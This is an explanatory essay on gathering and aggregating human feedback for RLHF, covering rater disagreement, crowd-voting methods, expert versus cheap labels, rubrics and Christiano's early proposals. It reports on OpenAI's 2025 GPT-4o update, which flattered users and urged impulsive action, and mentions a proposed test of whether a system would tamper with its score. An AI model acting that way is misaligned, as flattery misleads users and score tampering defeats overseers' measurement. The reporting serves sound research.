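Averaging raters' preferences does not resolve their disagreements. Suppose 60 per cent of raters want a chatbot to refuse a request and 40 per cent want it to answer. A policy trained on a single reward model may learn to refuse every time, so the minority never gets the response it prefers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* criticizes the usual methods for treating such differences as noise.

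Some evidence suggests that a small group's preferences can predict other people's. Ouyang's team divided its contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the group left out with 69.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.4 per cent for the groups they were trained on. The drop is small, but all five groups were recruited through the same suppliers and passed the same screening.

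A developer could draw the panel from the public, or at least from the people the system will affect. Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving extra weight to members of a minority group when a text affects that group most. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) points out that each voter in an election can rank all the candidates, but a rater sees only a few outputs, and nothing guarantees which raters will see which ones. Even a perfectly representative panel could therefore produce skewed labels, for example if its younger members judged most of the questions about pensions. A public panel also has more legitimacy than an expert panel but less knowledge, since most members of the public cannot review a diagnosis.

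With written principles, the public could help decide what a good answer should do, and experts could judge whether a particular answer does it. Ouyang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's proposal to look for fair principles that people with very different moral beliefs could endorse. Publishing the principles would at least let outsiders object to choices such as putting helpfulness before truthfulness. But somebody would still have to interpret the principles, and HealthBench's physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of cases even with written criteria.

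Developers could also keep different groups' preferences separate and train models that adapt to each. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, had an AI predict each person's preferences from a profile and used part of a limited supply of human labels on the people whose preferences it predicted worst. The resulting models also got better at predicting the preferences of people outside the training data, although the people in this experiment were simulated. Adapting to different preferences works best when one person's answer doesn't affect anyone else. A tutor can give hints to one student and full solutions to another. But if one user wants help writing a cruel message and another thinks chatbots should refuse, the chatbot's answer also affects the person who would receive the message.

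## Can many ordinary raters replace a few trusted ones?

A developer who is short of expert time could ask several ordinary raters about each item and combine their answers. This works well if the raters make different mistakes. Suppose each rater picks the better of two answers 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority of three raters is right if all three are right (0.7³, or 34 per cent of the time) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44 per cent), which makes 78 per cent in total. A majority of nine is right 90 per cent of the time, matching an expert with the same accuracy, and a majority of 25 is right 98 per cent of the time.

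By the same arithmetic, when each rater is right less than half the time, a majority vote is right even less often. If each rater picks the better answer 30 per cent of the time, a majority of nine picks it 10 per cent of the time.

### When most raters make the same mistake

Most real collections contain some items of each kind. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of answers. On 800 ordinary pairs, each rater picks the better answer 80 per cent of the time. In the other 200, the worse answer has an impressive list of links that don't work. Few raters click on the links, as Anthropic found with its crowdworkers, so each rater is right only 30 per cent of the time. Overall, the raters' average accuracy is still 70 per cent.

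| Raters per pair | Right on 800 ordinary pairs | Right on 200 pairs with dead links | Total right | Total if raters were 70% accurate on every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 60 | 700 | 700 |
| 3 | 717 | 43 | 760 | 784 |
| 9 | 784 | 20 | 804 | 901 |
| 25 | 800 | 3 | 803 | 983 |

Using nine raters instead of one corrects 144 ordinary pairs but turns 40 of the others from right to wrong. Raising the number to 25 nearly triples the cost and doesn't improve accuracy. An expert who clicked on the links and was right on 85 per cent of all pairs would be more accurate than a crowd of any size.

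The vote counts give little warning that most raters are wrong. With 25 raters, about 20 choose the better answer in an ordinary pair, and 17 or 18 choose the worse answer in a pair with dead links. A developer who saw only the votes would think the second kind of pair was slightly harder. Raters who secretly consult the same chatbot cause a similar problem, because nine votes that copy its opinion provide no more information than one.

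Voting also assumes that there is a right answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether combining the judgments of people who disagree recovers a true signal. Some people have a stable preference between two answers, but others have only a weak one or form one only because they were asked.

### Learning whom to trust from agreement

Some raters are better than others, so a developer may want to give the better ones more weight. But grading the raters seems to require the right answers, which the developer is still trying to find. Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a way around this problem in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, for medical records where nobody knew the patients' true responses.

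Their method gives each rater a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix. For each true category, the table lists how likely the rater is to give each label. It can therefore describe a lenient rater who accepts nearly all good answers and many bad ones. The procedure is as follows:

1. Make a first guess at the true category of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each rater gave each label to items in each category. The counts fill in the tables.
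3. Use the tables to work out how probable each category is for each item.
4. Go back to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, and repeat until the numbers settle.

In step 3, the probability that an item belongs to category t is proportional to

π_t × C_1(t, y_1) × C_2(t, y_2) × …

where π_t is the share of all items in category t, and C_1(t, y_1) is the probability that rater 1 gives the label y_1 to an item in that category. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are safe. Rater A recognises 90 per cent of safe answers and 80 per cent of unsafe ones, while raters B and C are right 60 per cent of the time on both. A calls an answer unsafe, and B and C call it safe. These labels would occur with probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if the answer were safe, and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.128 if it were unsafe. The answer is therefore unsafe with probability 0.128/0.164, or 78 per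 cent, and A outvotes the other two.

The method assumes that a rater's error rates are the same for every item in a category and that raters make mistakes independently. The correct label must also be more likely, on average, than any particular wrong one. Even then, a bad first guess can leave the procedure stuck on a poor solution. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, fixed this by splitting the raters into three groups and using the patterns of agreement between groups to make the first estimate of the tables. They proved that the result is close to the best possible if the assumptions hold.

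Dead links break the assumption of independence. If a large crowd rates the 1,000 pairs above, its majority is wrong on nearly all of the 200 with dead links. An expert who is right every time agrees with that majority on 80 per cent of pairs, and an ordinary rater agrees with it on 78 per cent. A rater who judges ordinary pairs perfectly but always misjudges those with dead links agrees with it on 100 per cent. The method would rank that rater as the most reliable and count the expert's most valuable judgements as errors.

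*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this method to 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers by 227 raters, some of them experts. The average reliability score was 0.65 out of 1. Some raters scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled too few items for a stable estimate. The method classified 29 per cent of the comparisons as ties, compared with 12 per cent under simple voting, and left them out of training. It also gave less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagreed.

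With one common training method, this approach raised a Llama model's win rate against an older GPT-4 on a set of hard questions to 46.6 per cent, from 43.7 per cent when all raters counted equally. A Qwen model's win rate fell from 78.2 to 77.1 per cent. The gains were larger with a training method that is more sensitive to bad labels. An AI judge picks the winners on this benchmark, so the results don't show whether experts would have preferred the new answers. A rater's "reliability" here also partly measures how much they agree with the other raters.

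A developer can learn from a consistently wrong rater by reversing their answers. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reliability b in the usual formula for raters' choices with a trust value that can be negative. A negative value reverses the rater's preferences. However, changing the sign of every trust value and every quality score leaves the labels equally probable, so a developer cannot tell from the data which version is true.

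Hosseini and colleagues' method starts with no assumptions about quality, so the majority of raters determines the result. In 200 simulations with three reliable raters and one "reversed" rater, who tended to prefer the worse option, the method found the right version every time. With one reliable rater and three reversed ones, it always found the wrong version. In a further test with ten raters, it was right in about 99 per cent of runs when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones, but did no better than about chance when the numbers were equal.

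For the method to reverse a rater's answers, the rater must also be wrong more often than right. A simulated rater who only mildly favoured the worse option still got a negative trust value, but a weaker one. When a rater gave reversed answers a quarter or half of the time and reliable ones otherwise, the trust value was near zero or slightly positive, so the method gave that rater less weight but did not reverse the answers. People who fall for dead links but judge other answers well would probably keep a positive trust value, so the method would not correct their mistake.

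### Test questions

A developer can check raters without relying on the crowd's own opinion by hiding questions with known answers among the real ones and grading each rater on them. These questions will reveal the shared mistake if they include pairs with dead links, but if they are all ordinary pairs, a typical rater will score 80 per cent and the mistake will go unnoticed. Easy questions are the least likely to expose a mistake that most people make, though developers may be tempted to choose them because nobody disputes the answers.

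Short tests measure a rater's accuracy only roughly. A rater who is right 70 per cent of the time will usually score between 50 and 90 per cent on 20 questions. Narrowing that range to 64–76 per cent takes about 200 questions. Experts have to prepare only one set, because all the raters can answer the same 200. However, the raters must not recognise the test questions or share the answers.

The test questions also need settled answers. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) gives the example of translating a paragraph, where different answers can be equally good. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) makes a similar point about preference comparisons, which have no established right answer to check a rater against. A trusted panel can supply its own answers, but the test then measures agreement with the panel. And if no rater in the crowd clicks on links, the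 test will show that the crowd is unsuitable but won't provide anyone better.

### How a few trusted answers can vouch for a crowd

Steinhardt and colleagues found a way to use a small number of trusted ratings without grading each worker separately. In their setting, a manager wants to pick out the best items but can personally rate only a few. Some of the workers who rate items are reliable, and the rest may do anything, including conspire with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave.

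Reliable workers roughly agree about which items are better, so their ratings form one large cluster. If a quarter of the workers are reliable, there can be at most four separate clusters of that size. The manager rates some randomly chosen items and keeps the cluster that matches those ratings best. Any two workers have rated almost no items in common, so the algorithm first has to estimate the missing ratings by looking for a few broad patterns that explain the ratings it has.

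The manager's own ratings are necessary when reliable workers are in the minority, because dishonest workers could copy the reliable workers' pattern of ratings but apply it to different items. The two groups would then look equally consistent.

Let α be the fraction of workers who are reliable, β the fraction of items the manager wants to select, and ε the loss in average quality that the manager will accept, on a scale from 0 to 1. With as many workers as items, the method succeeds with probability of at least 99 per cent if, up to constant factors,

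- each worker rates 1/(βα³ε⁴) items, and
- the manager rates log(1/(αβε))/(βε²) items.

Neither figure depends on the number of items. A manager who has rated enough items to select from a million can select from a billion without rating any more. If there are more items than workers, each worker's load rises in proportion, but the manager's does not.

The number of ratings required can still be very large. Suppose half the workers are reliable and the manager wants the better half of the items, with a loss of no more than 0.1. If we set the unknown constants to 1, the manager rates about 740 items and each worker rates 160,000. At five minutes per rating, that is more than 13,000 hours per worker. Steinhardt and colleagues showed that the manager's number is close to the minimum, but thought the workers' number could probably be reduced. The formula they hoped for would give about 140 ratings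 per worker in this example.

The guarantee also requires reliable workers to make independent errors and to rank items roughly as the manager does. They may be harsher or more lenient than the manager. Formally, if the manager's true ratings r put item j above item k, a reliable worker's average ratings A must satisfy

r_j − r_k ≤ L(A_j − A_k) + ε₀

where L allows for workers who use a narrower range of scores and ε₀ is the permitted disagreement. The final loss can then be as high as (L + 1)ε + ε₀. If even the best workers overrate answers with dead links, ε₀ has to be large enough to cover that mistake, and the guarantee becomes weaker by the same amount. A few trusted ratings can therefore protect against a bad majority, but only if enough other workers share the manager's standard.

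*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016), by the same three researchers, extends the idea from ratings to data in general. It assumes that a fraction α of the data is real and the rest can be anything. When α is half or less, an algorithm may be unable to tell which answer is right, because the false data could be a shifted copy of the real data. It can still produce a short list of candidate answers with at least one close to the truth, because false data that resemble the real data do little harm and very different false data form their own clusters. A few verified data points are then enough to choose among the candidates, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

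If only a tenth of raters clicked on links, a list of the raters' standards might include one that rewards long lists of links and another that rewards links that work. Experts could choose between the two by judging a few pairs of answers that the standards rank differently. A majority vote would favour the first standard, because nine-tenths of the raters follow it.

Charikar and colleagues proved their clearest result for estimating an average. The list has roughly 1/α entries, and the best of them is within a constant multiple of

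σ√(log(2/α)/α)

of the true average, where σ limits how widely the real data spread in any one direction. With α = 0.1, this comes to about 5.5σ. That may sound poor, but in data with 10,000 dimensions a typical real point is about 100σ from the average. The result requires at least d/α data points in d dimensions, or 100,000 in this example.

The theory is much less useful for classification, where the guarantee allows a loss of up to a multiple of 1/√α. When α = 0.1, 1/√α is about 3, but a model that always assigns each of two answers a 50% probability has a loss of only 0.69. Fitting a reward model to preference comparisons is a similar classification problem, so the guarantee helps little with RLHF.

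Even when the task is only to estimate an average, a few verified points cannot make up for a list of inaccurate candidate estimates. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods produced only low-accuracy lists, so the answers chosen with trusted data also had large errors. It calls the best way to combine a small trusted set with a large untrusted one an open question.

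### When skill varies by subject

A single reliability score is misleading if a rater is excellent on one subject and poor on another. A cardiologist may be the best person to judge an answer about heart drugs but no better than anyone else on tax law. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) tested how much these differences in expertise matter.

They simulated four raters, each reliable in one region of a task and close to guessing far from it. They used the raters' comparisons to train a system to balance a pole on a cart and, separately, to make a simulated figure walk. In one condition, the system sent each comparison to a random rater, and in another, to the rater most skilled at judging it. The scores below, out of 1,000, are averages and standard deviations over five runs.

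| Who judged each comparison | Pole on a cart | Walking figure |
|---|---|---|
| A random rater | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| The most skilled rater | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| The most skilled rater, with comparisons chosen to suit the raters | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Some comparisons fell between the raters' specialties, so no rater could judge them well. For the last row, the system favoured pairs on which its own reward estimates disagreed and pairs of similar attempts, which were more likely to fall within one rater's specialty. Choosing only similar pairs reduced the pole-balancing score to 580, possibly because the system often learned little from them.

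The improvement on the walking task is large and clear. On the pole task, scores varied too much between runs for five runs to give a good estimate of the gain. The system also had each rater's exact skill level for every comparison, which no developer has for real people, so the result shows what a developer could gain from that information but not how to get it. The simulated raters' errors were random, so the experiment did not test the effect of a bias shared by all four.

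Some later work doesn't require knowing each rater's skill in advance. Barnett and colleagues still assumed in 2023 that it was known when they studied which rater to ask, but in Freedman's next paper the system estimates it. According to Hosseini and colleagues, a method by Czempin and colleagues learns how each rater's skill varies by subject from the comparisons themselves. The method assumes that no rater is systematically wrong and uses a small set of trusted comparisons to choose between versions of the model.

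### What ChatGPT's users rewarded

ChatGPT's users are the largest crowd of raters available to OpenAI, and they can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

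The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. In an early assessment, OpenAI thought the ratings had combined with changes involving the model's memory of past conversations and more recent training data to weaken its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The assessment doesn't establish how much of the problem the ratings caused.

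Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the favourable numbers from users against a few experts' vague unease and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

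A larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same mistake. The users may well have been right about which answers they liked, but a thumbs-up does not show whether the answer was good for them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

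The problem was clear after two days of use. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let some users try certain models early and comment on them directly. The company still called user feedback critical to its decisions, but it committed to blocking a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even if trial users like it.

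## On a fixed budget, when do few expert labels beat many cheap ones?

A developer who can afford 1,000 expert labels could instead buy 10,000 labels at a tenth of the price, or a mix of the two. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) tested which purchase trains the best model. There was little public research on the question at the time, and this seems to be the first systematic study of it with language models.

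### Cheap labels first, then accurate ones

The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a suggested answer to a question about a social situation was right. The correct answers supplied with each dataset served as expert labels and cost 1 unit each. The cheap labels came from a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and cost 0.1 units each. Mallen and Belrose trained a model with 8 billion parameters on cheap labels until it stopped improving, then on expert labels for other questions. They tried different mixtures of the two at each budget and recorded the best. They then repeated this with cheap labels at 0.5 units each. The table gives average scores over three sets of questions, on which guessing would score 50 per cent.

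| Budget | Accuracy, cheap labels at 0.1 | Share of labels that were cheap | Accuracy, cheap labels at 0.5 | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | all | 50% | none |
| 65 | 70% | all | 56% | 90% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% | 63% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% | 80% | none |
| 4,097 | 87% | none | 87% | none |

The shares are fractions of the number of labels, not of the budget. When a cheap label cost 0.1 units, the best mixture for 257 units was roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 accurate ones, so slightly more than half the budget went to accurate labels.

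Mallen and Belrose describe three regimes. In the quantity-dominant regime, it is best to spend the whole budget on cheap labels. A budget of 65 buys either 650 cheap labels or 65 accurate ones, and 65 are too few to teach the model the task. Many of the cheap labels are wrong, but more are right, so on balance training on them improves the model.

In the mixed regime, the developer can afford enough cheap labels to teach the model nearly everything such labels can, but not enough accurate labels to rely on those alone. Ten more cheap labels then barely help, so the developer gains more by spending the same money on one accurate label. In the quality-dominant regime, the developer can afford enough accurate labels to teach the model the whole task, so money spent on cheap ones is wasted.

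On a wider set of five tasks, cheap labels alone were best up to a budget of 64, mixtures were best at 256 and 512, and accurate labels alone were best from 1,024. In the table, the best mixture at a budget of 1,025 still includes some cheap labels, but they use only about 4 per cent of it.

The small model had already been trained on 8,000 correct answers, and the budgets don't include their cost. Leaving it out is reasonable if the model stands in for cheap human raters, who already know something when they start. But a developer who had to train the cheap rater this way would first pay 8,000 units, nearly twice the largest budget in the table.

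### How much the model already knows

Mallen and Belrose also tested how the trade-off changes with model size, a question Shlegeris had raised. They used MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, with cheap labels that were 70 per cent accurate. Neither 256 nor 1,024 accurate labels reliably got good answers from the 8-billion-parameter model, but the same numbers brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reached 92 per cent accuracy with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted, so they never found a budget small enough to make cheap labels worthwhile for it.

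Larger models probably need fewer labels because they have already learned most of the task from the text they were trained on, so the labels only have to show them what the developer is asking for. In support of this explanation, adding two worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points for the same money, and it hardly mattered whether the answers in the examples were right.

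Mallen and Belrose call their evidence on model size weak, because OpenAI's service may train models differently and GPT-4o mini's earlier training may have made exam questions especially easy for it. If the pattern holds for today's much larger models, developers could often buy only expert labels, as Shlegeris suggested. But this works only for judgements the model can already make. If the right verdict depends on a hospital's own rules about when to refer a patient, the model has to learn those rules from the labels.

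The experiments covered only yes-or-no questions with known answers, and a small model's mistakes may differ from those of tired or unqualified people. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with human raters or on tasks as hard as code review.

### Testing two models on a budget

Developers also need labels to test models, and cheap ones work surprisingly well for this. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied how to determine which of two finished classifiers (here, models that sort items into two categories) is more accurate. Developers usually have several raters label each test item and take the majority verdict. Dorner and Hardt proved that, with a large enough budget, it is better to label more items once each.

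Suppose one classifier is right 80 per cent of the time, another 75 per cent, and raters 70 per cent, with all errors independent. If the developer collects one label on each of 3,000 items, the better classifier will score higher about 97 per cent of the time. With three labels on each of 1,000 items, the majority verdict is right 78 per cent of the time, but the better classifier will score higher only about 94 per cent of the time.

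If a label is right with probability q, the expected gap between the classifiers' test scores is their true gap multiplied by 2q − 1, a factor that is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect rater. Taking the majority of three labels per item multiplies this factor by at most 1.5. Tripling the number of items instead reduces random variation, which helps as much as multiplying the gap by √3 (about 1.73). The proof applies to large samples, but Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings, including small samples, and found no real exception.

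This result is consistent with the finding that accurate labels are sometimes worth ten times the price. Dorner and Hardt compare two ways of using the same raters, and a majority vote is an expensive way to improve accuracy. In the example, it triples the price of a label for an extra 8 percentage points. Hiring experts may be a better use of the money. If expert labels were always right and cost three times as much as ordinary ones, the developer could afford 1,000 and would identify the better classifier more than 99 per cent of the time. At ten times the price, the developer could afford only 300 and would identify it about 93 per cent of the time, so the 3,000 ordinary labels would be the better choice.

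Labels can also be less accurate for testing than for training. A test only has to show which model is better, so random errors that lower both scores do little harm, whereas a model in training has to learn the right answer to each kind of question. Evidence on whether to label training items twice is mixed. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) deliberately mislabelled images of handwritten digits and found that as errors increased, relabelling old images became more useful than labelling new ones. But Dorner and Hardt cite an experiment with language models and realistic errors in which labelling new items was the better use of the budget.

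The theorem can fail when the raters' errors favour the worse model. In the earlier example, most ordinary raters fell for the dead links in 200 of 1,000 pairs. An AI rater that was always right would agree with a single ordinary label on about 700 pairs. One that fell for every dead link but made no other mistakes would agree on about 780, so the developer would choose the worse rater. Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels on a small sample to check the instructions and the choice of raters. Here, the sample would need labels from someone who clicks on links.

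### Rubrics from experts and from models

Experts can also write rubrics instead of judging answers one by one. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on about 900 tasks, many of them in business writing and scheduling. Experts had written 10 to 40 criteria for each task. An AI rater checked each answer against the criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria the answer met. On new tasks, the average share rose from 57.9 to 73.4 per cent. A model about 60 times larger, without this training, scored 73.9 per cent. The small model also gained 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside tests.

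The experts tested each criterion before using it. They graded an answer by hand, checked that the AI rater agreed, then edited the answer to change the correct verdict and checked again. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration. The AI rater counted "his heart" as a violation, so the expert rewrote the criterion to define poetic alliteration.

Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells expert labels, and their main result comes from a single training run. They did not train a second model on cheaper rubrics bought with the same budget. Their nearest comparison is with another team, whose model gained 6.7 points using model-written rubrics, while the Surge AI model gained 8.4 on the same test. They call this only suggestive, because the two teams used different models and training methods.

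They also cite a gap in accuracy of roughly 27 percentage points between human-written and model-written rubrics. The figure comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which had AI raters pick the better answer in 1,147 pairs and changed only the rubric. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly 38.8 per cent of the time without a rubric, 57.8 per cent with its own rubric, and 84.9 per cent with a human-written one. Across seven AI raters, the gap between the two kinds of rubric ranged from 22 to 28 points.

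In one pair, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but did not give an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3 per cent.

The 27 points measure how accurately an AI rater judges, not how much a policy learns from it. Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, so the gap on everyday questions is probably smaller. But on these pairs, generating more rubrics with a model did not make up for the lack of human-written ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was right 75 per cent of the time with two human-written criteria per question and 85 per cent with eight, but stayed at about 57 per cent however many rubrics it generated.

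Some evidence suggests a gap in training too. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), models trained on medical rubrics that an AI wrote unaided did worse than models trained on rubrics written using reference answers. Automatic methods have since improved. In *Rubricon* (2026), a system refines its own rubrics in two rounds, and a model trained on them scored higher against experts' medical criteria than one trained on the strongest rival automatic rubrics. The experiment did not include a model trained on the experts' own criteria, so it doesn't show how much of the gap remains. Expert rubrics can also serve as examples. According to *RubricRAG* (2026), a model writes rubrics more like those people write when it is shown the rubrics for similar questions.

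### Dividing the money between scores and comparisons

A developer may also have to choose between two kinds of human judgement, such as exact scores and quick comparisons. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to divide the budget between them, called Preference-Calibrated Active Learning. The method is meant to estimate a statistic, not to train a model. In the paper's main example, the statistic was how strongly hedging words such as "maybe" are associated with politeness in online requests.

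Two AI models first guess the politeness score of every request, at no cost. For a price of 1, a person says which guess is closer to the truth. For a higher price, a person gives the true score, which also settles which guess was closer. The method then works as follows:

1. Take a pilot batch with true scores, and use it to learn how the AI guesses go wrong and how much each kind of judgement would reduce the uncertainty in the final estimate.
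2. Give every other item a probability of receiving a true score, a comparison or nothing. Set the probabilities to make the estimate as precise as possible within the budget, which directs more money to the most informative items.
3. Buy the judgements and calculate the estimate. Give extra weight to scored items that had a low chance of being scored, so that the selection doesn't distort the result, and use the comparisons and AI guesses to reduce the remaining error.

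Comparisons cannot fully replace true scores. If both AI models rate every request far too highly, a person can say which guess is closer but not how far off it is. Dong and colleagues proved that the uncertainty grows without limit as the share of true scores approaches zero, unless true scores add nothing to what the comparisons already reveal.

Whether to also buy comparisons depends on their price and how much information they add to the free guesses. If a true score costs ten times as much as a comparison but adds only four times as much information, the best plan includes some comparisons.

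In the politeness test, the method gave more precise estimates than spending the whole budget on true scores, and its margins of error were about as reliable as claimed. However, Dong and colleagues calculated the comparisons from existing human scores, so they contained none of the mistakes real people would make. The budget also excluded the 1,000 true scores in the pilot batch, which were not used in the final estimate.

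### A rule of thumb

Let r be the price of an expert label divided by the price of a cheap one, and q the share of cheap labels that are right. If expert labels are always right and the cheap ones have only random errors, the reasoning behind Dorner and Hardt's result suggests that r cheap labels are worth more than one expert label when

r(2q − 1)² > 1

| Price ratio r | Example | Cheap labels must be right more than |
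|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | Expert at $110 an hour, general rater at $31 | 77% of the time |
| 10 | Mallen and Belrose's main experiment | 66% of the time |
| 100 | Human label at $1, AI label at 1 cent | 55% of the time |
| 900 | Five-minute expert comparison, AI label at 1 cent | 52% of the time |

The formula is about testing models, so it is only a rough guide to training, where more cheap labels stop helping once the model has learned what it can from them. AI labels are so cheap that even a rater slightly better than a coin flip would be a bargain if its errors were random, but they are unlikely to be. If the cheap labels share a mistake, the developer needs expert labels on the affected cases even at a high price, so it is worth measuring q separately for each kind of case.

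The number of expert labels needed depends on what the model already knows. A developer can train the model on a few dozen, double the number, and test it each time on other expert labels. If accuracy is high and has levelled off, expert labels alone are enough. If accuracy would still be rising when the money ran out, the developer should train on cheap labels first and spend the rest of the budget on expert labels for the final stage. This works only if the cheap labels pass the price test and don't share a serious mistake.

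## How is an AI trained to judge as the experts would?

Once a developer has some expert labels, the next step is to train a model to predict how the experts would judge the cases they haven't labeled. Paul Christiano, then a PhD student at Berkeley, worked on this problem in blog posts in 2015 and 2016, copies of which appeared on the website Arbital.

### Predicting what a person would say

In Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, Christiano considered a question-answering system that learns from people's ratings of its answers. Because the system needs new ratings as its answers change, Christiano suggested training an "evaluator" to predict the ratings and using its predictions to train the system, while the evaluator kept learning. Comparisons might suit the evaluator better than scores, because an answer that once deserved eight out of ten may deserve only five as the system improves, even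 though it still ranks the same against another answer.

Amodei and colleagues drew on another of Christiano's essays for semi-supervised reinforcement learning. Their most direct method was to train a model to predict the reward, use its predictions wherever the true reward was hidden, and rely on them less where the model was uncertain. They also proposed a test with an Atari game. The system would have to ask for its true score, for instance when an enemy ship blew up, and might soon learn that the number on the screen predicts it. Researchers could then let the system change that number without changing the true score, and see whether it cheated. A year later, Christiano and colleagues put reward prediction into practice with their reward model for robots and Atari games.

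Christiano went further in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. Before each action, the system predicts what a person would tell it to do if consulted, and acts on that prediction. It actually consults someone only perhaps once in 100,000 decisions. Choosing these decisions at random keeps them representative of the rest, as Christiano explained in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*.

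Because the questions are so rare, the person can spend hours on a decision that the AI made in a second. A group could also replace the person, and Christiano mentioned a whole democracy as an extreme case. The AI would then be imitating a more careful judgement than anyone could give in real time. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, recommended $50,000 for research on the idea, according to Kumar's *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (2016).

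An AI that predicts people badly will make mistakes that a person would have caught. If it predicts them well, its only failures will be rare prediction errors and mistakes the person would have made too. Christiano thought a sophisticated AI might need very few examples, because it could use other things it knew. For example, someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them, without needing examples of dropped boxes. An AI rater saves expert time in the same way, by using its general knowledge where the experts have said nothing, though it will sometimes judge these cases wrongly.

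The early proposal closest to Freedman's "small trusted set" concerned online discussions. *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (Christiano, 2016) suggested that a trusted moderator judge a limited number of comments and that a model predict the moderator's opinion of the rest, using other users' ratings as evidence. If one group of users reliably liked comments that the moderator removed, their approval could count against a comment. Christiano warned that the scheme couldn't work if the moderator were the only source of information about which comments were worth showing. That worry was reasonable in 2016, but a modern language model can read the comment itself, so it depends much less on other people's votes.

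### Imitating how an expert works

Instead of learning an expert's verdicts, a model can learn the steps by which the expert reaches an answer. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, used this approach for questions too hard for the expert to answer alone. The expert, H, splits a question into easier ones, passes them to copies of an AI called X, and combines the replies. To save H's time, a second model, H′, learns to do the splitting and combining. Four processes run at once:

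1. H answers some questions with X's help, and the system records every step H takes.
2. H′ trains on these records until it can predict H's next step.
3. H′ takes over H's role and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains on the answers from step 3, so that it learns to answer such questions directly.

One task was like finding where a card ends up after someone shuffles a 64-card deck the same way 20 times. H asks where the card is after 10 shuffles, then where a card in that position would be after 10 more. H′ only has to learn to halve the number of shuffles and ask twice, adding one extra shuffle if the number is odd. X has the much harder task of learning where any card ends up after any number of shuffles.

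Across five tasks, H had to supply between 6,000 and 24,000 steps, while a model trained in the ordinary way needed tens of millions of correct answers. But H was a short program the researchers had written, so the experiments don't show that real experts can split up their work like this, or that a model could learn it if they did. The researchers expected realistic tasks to need far more examples.

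Like a reward model, H′ also needed continual retraining, because X gave new kinds of reply as it improved.

### Five kinds of AI rater

With language models, developers now have several ways to build a rater. Suppose a panel of doctors compares two answers to someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and wants something for back pain. Answer A recommends ibuprofen, politely and at length. The doctors prefer Answer B, which is shorter, warns that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding, and suggests asking a pharmacist about alternatives.

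| AI rater | What the experts supply | What the model supplies | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Many verdicts | A guess at the reasons behind them | A number |
| Language model shown examples | A few judged cases | Most of the judgement | A verdict, often with reasons |
| Language model given a rubric | Criteria and their weights | A decision on whether the answer meets each one | A share of the points |
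| Language model trained on experts' reasoning | Written explanations with verdicts | Similar reasoning about new cases | Reasons, then a verdict |
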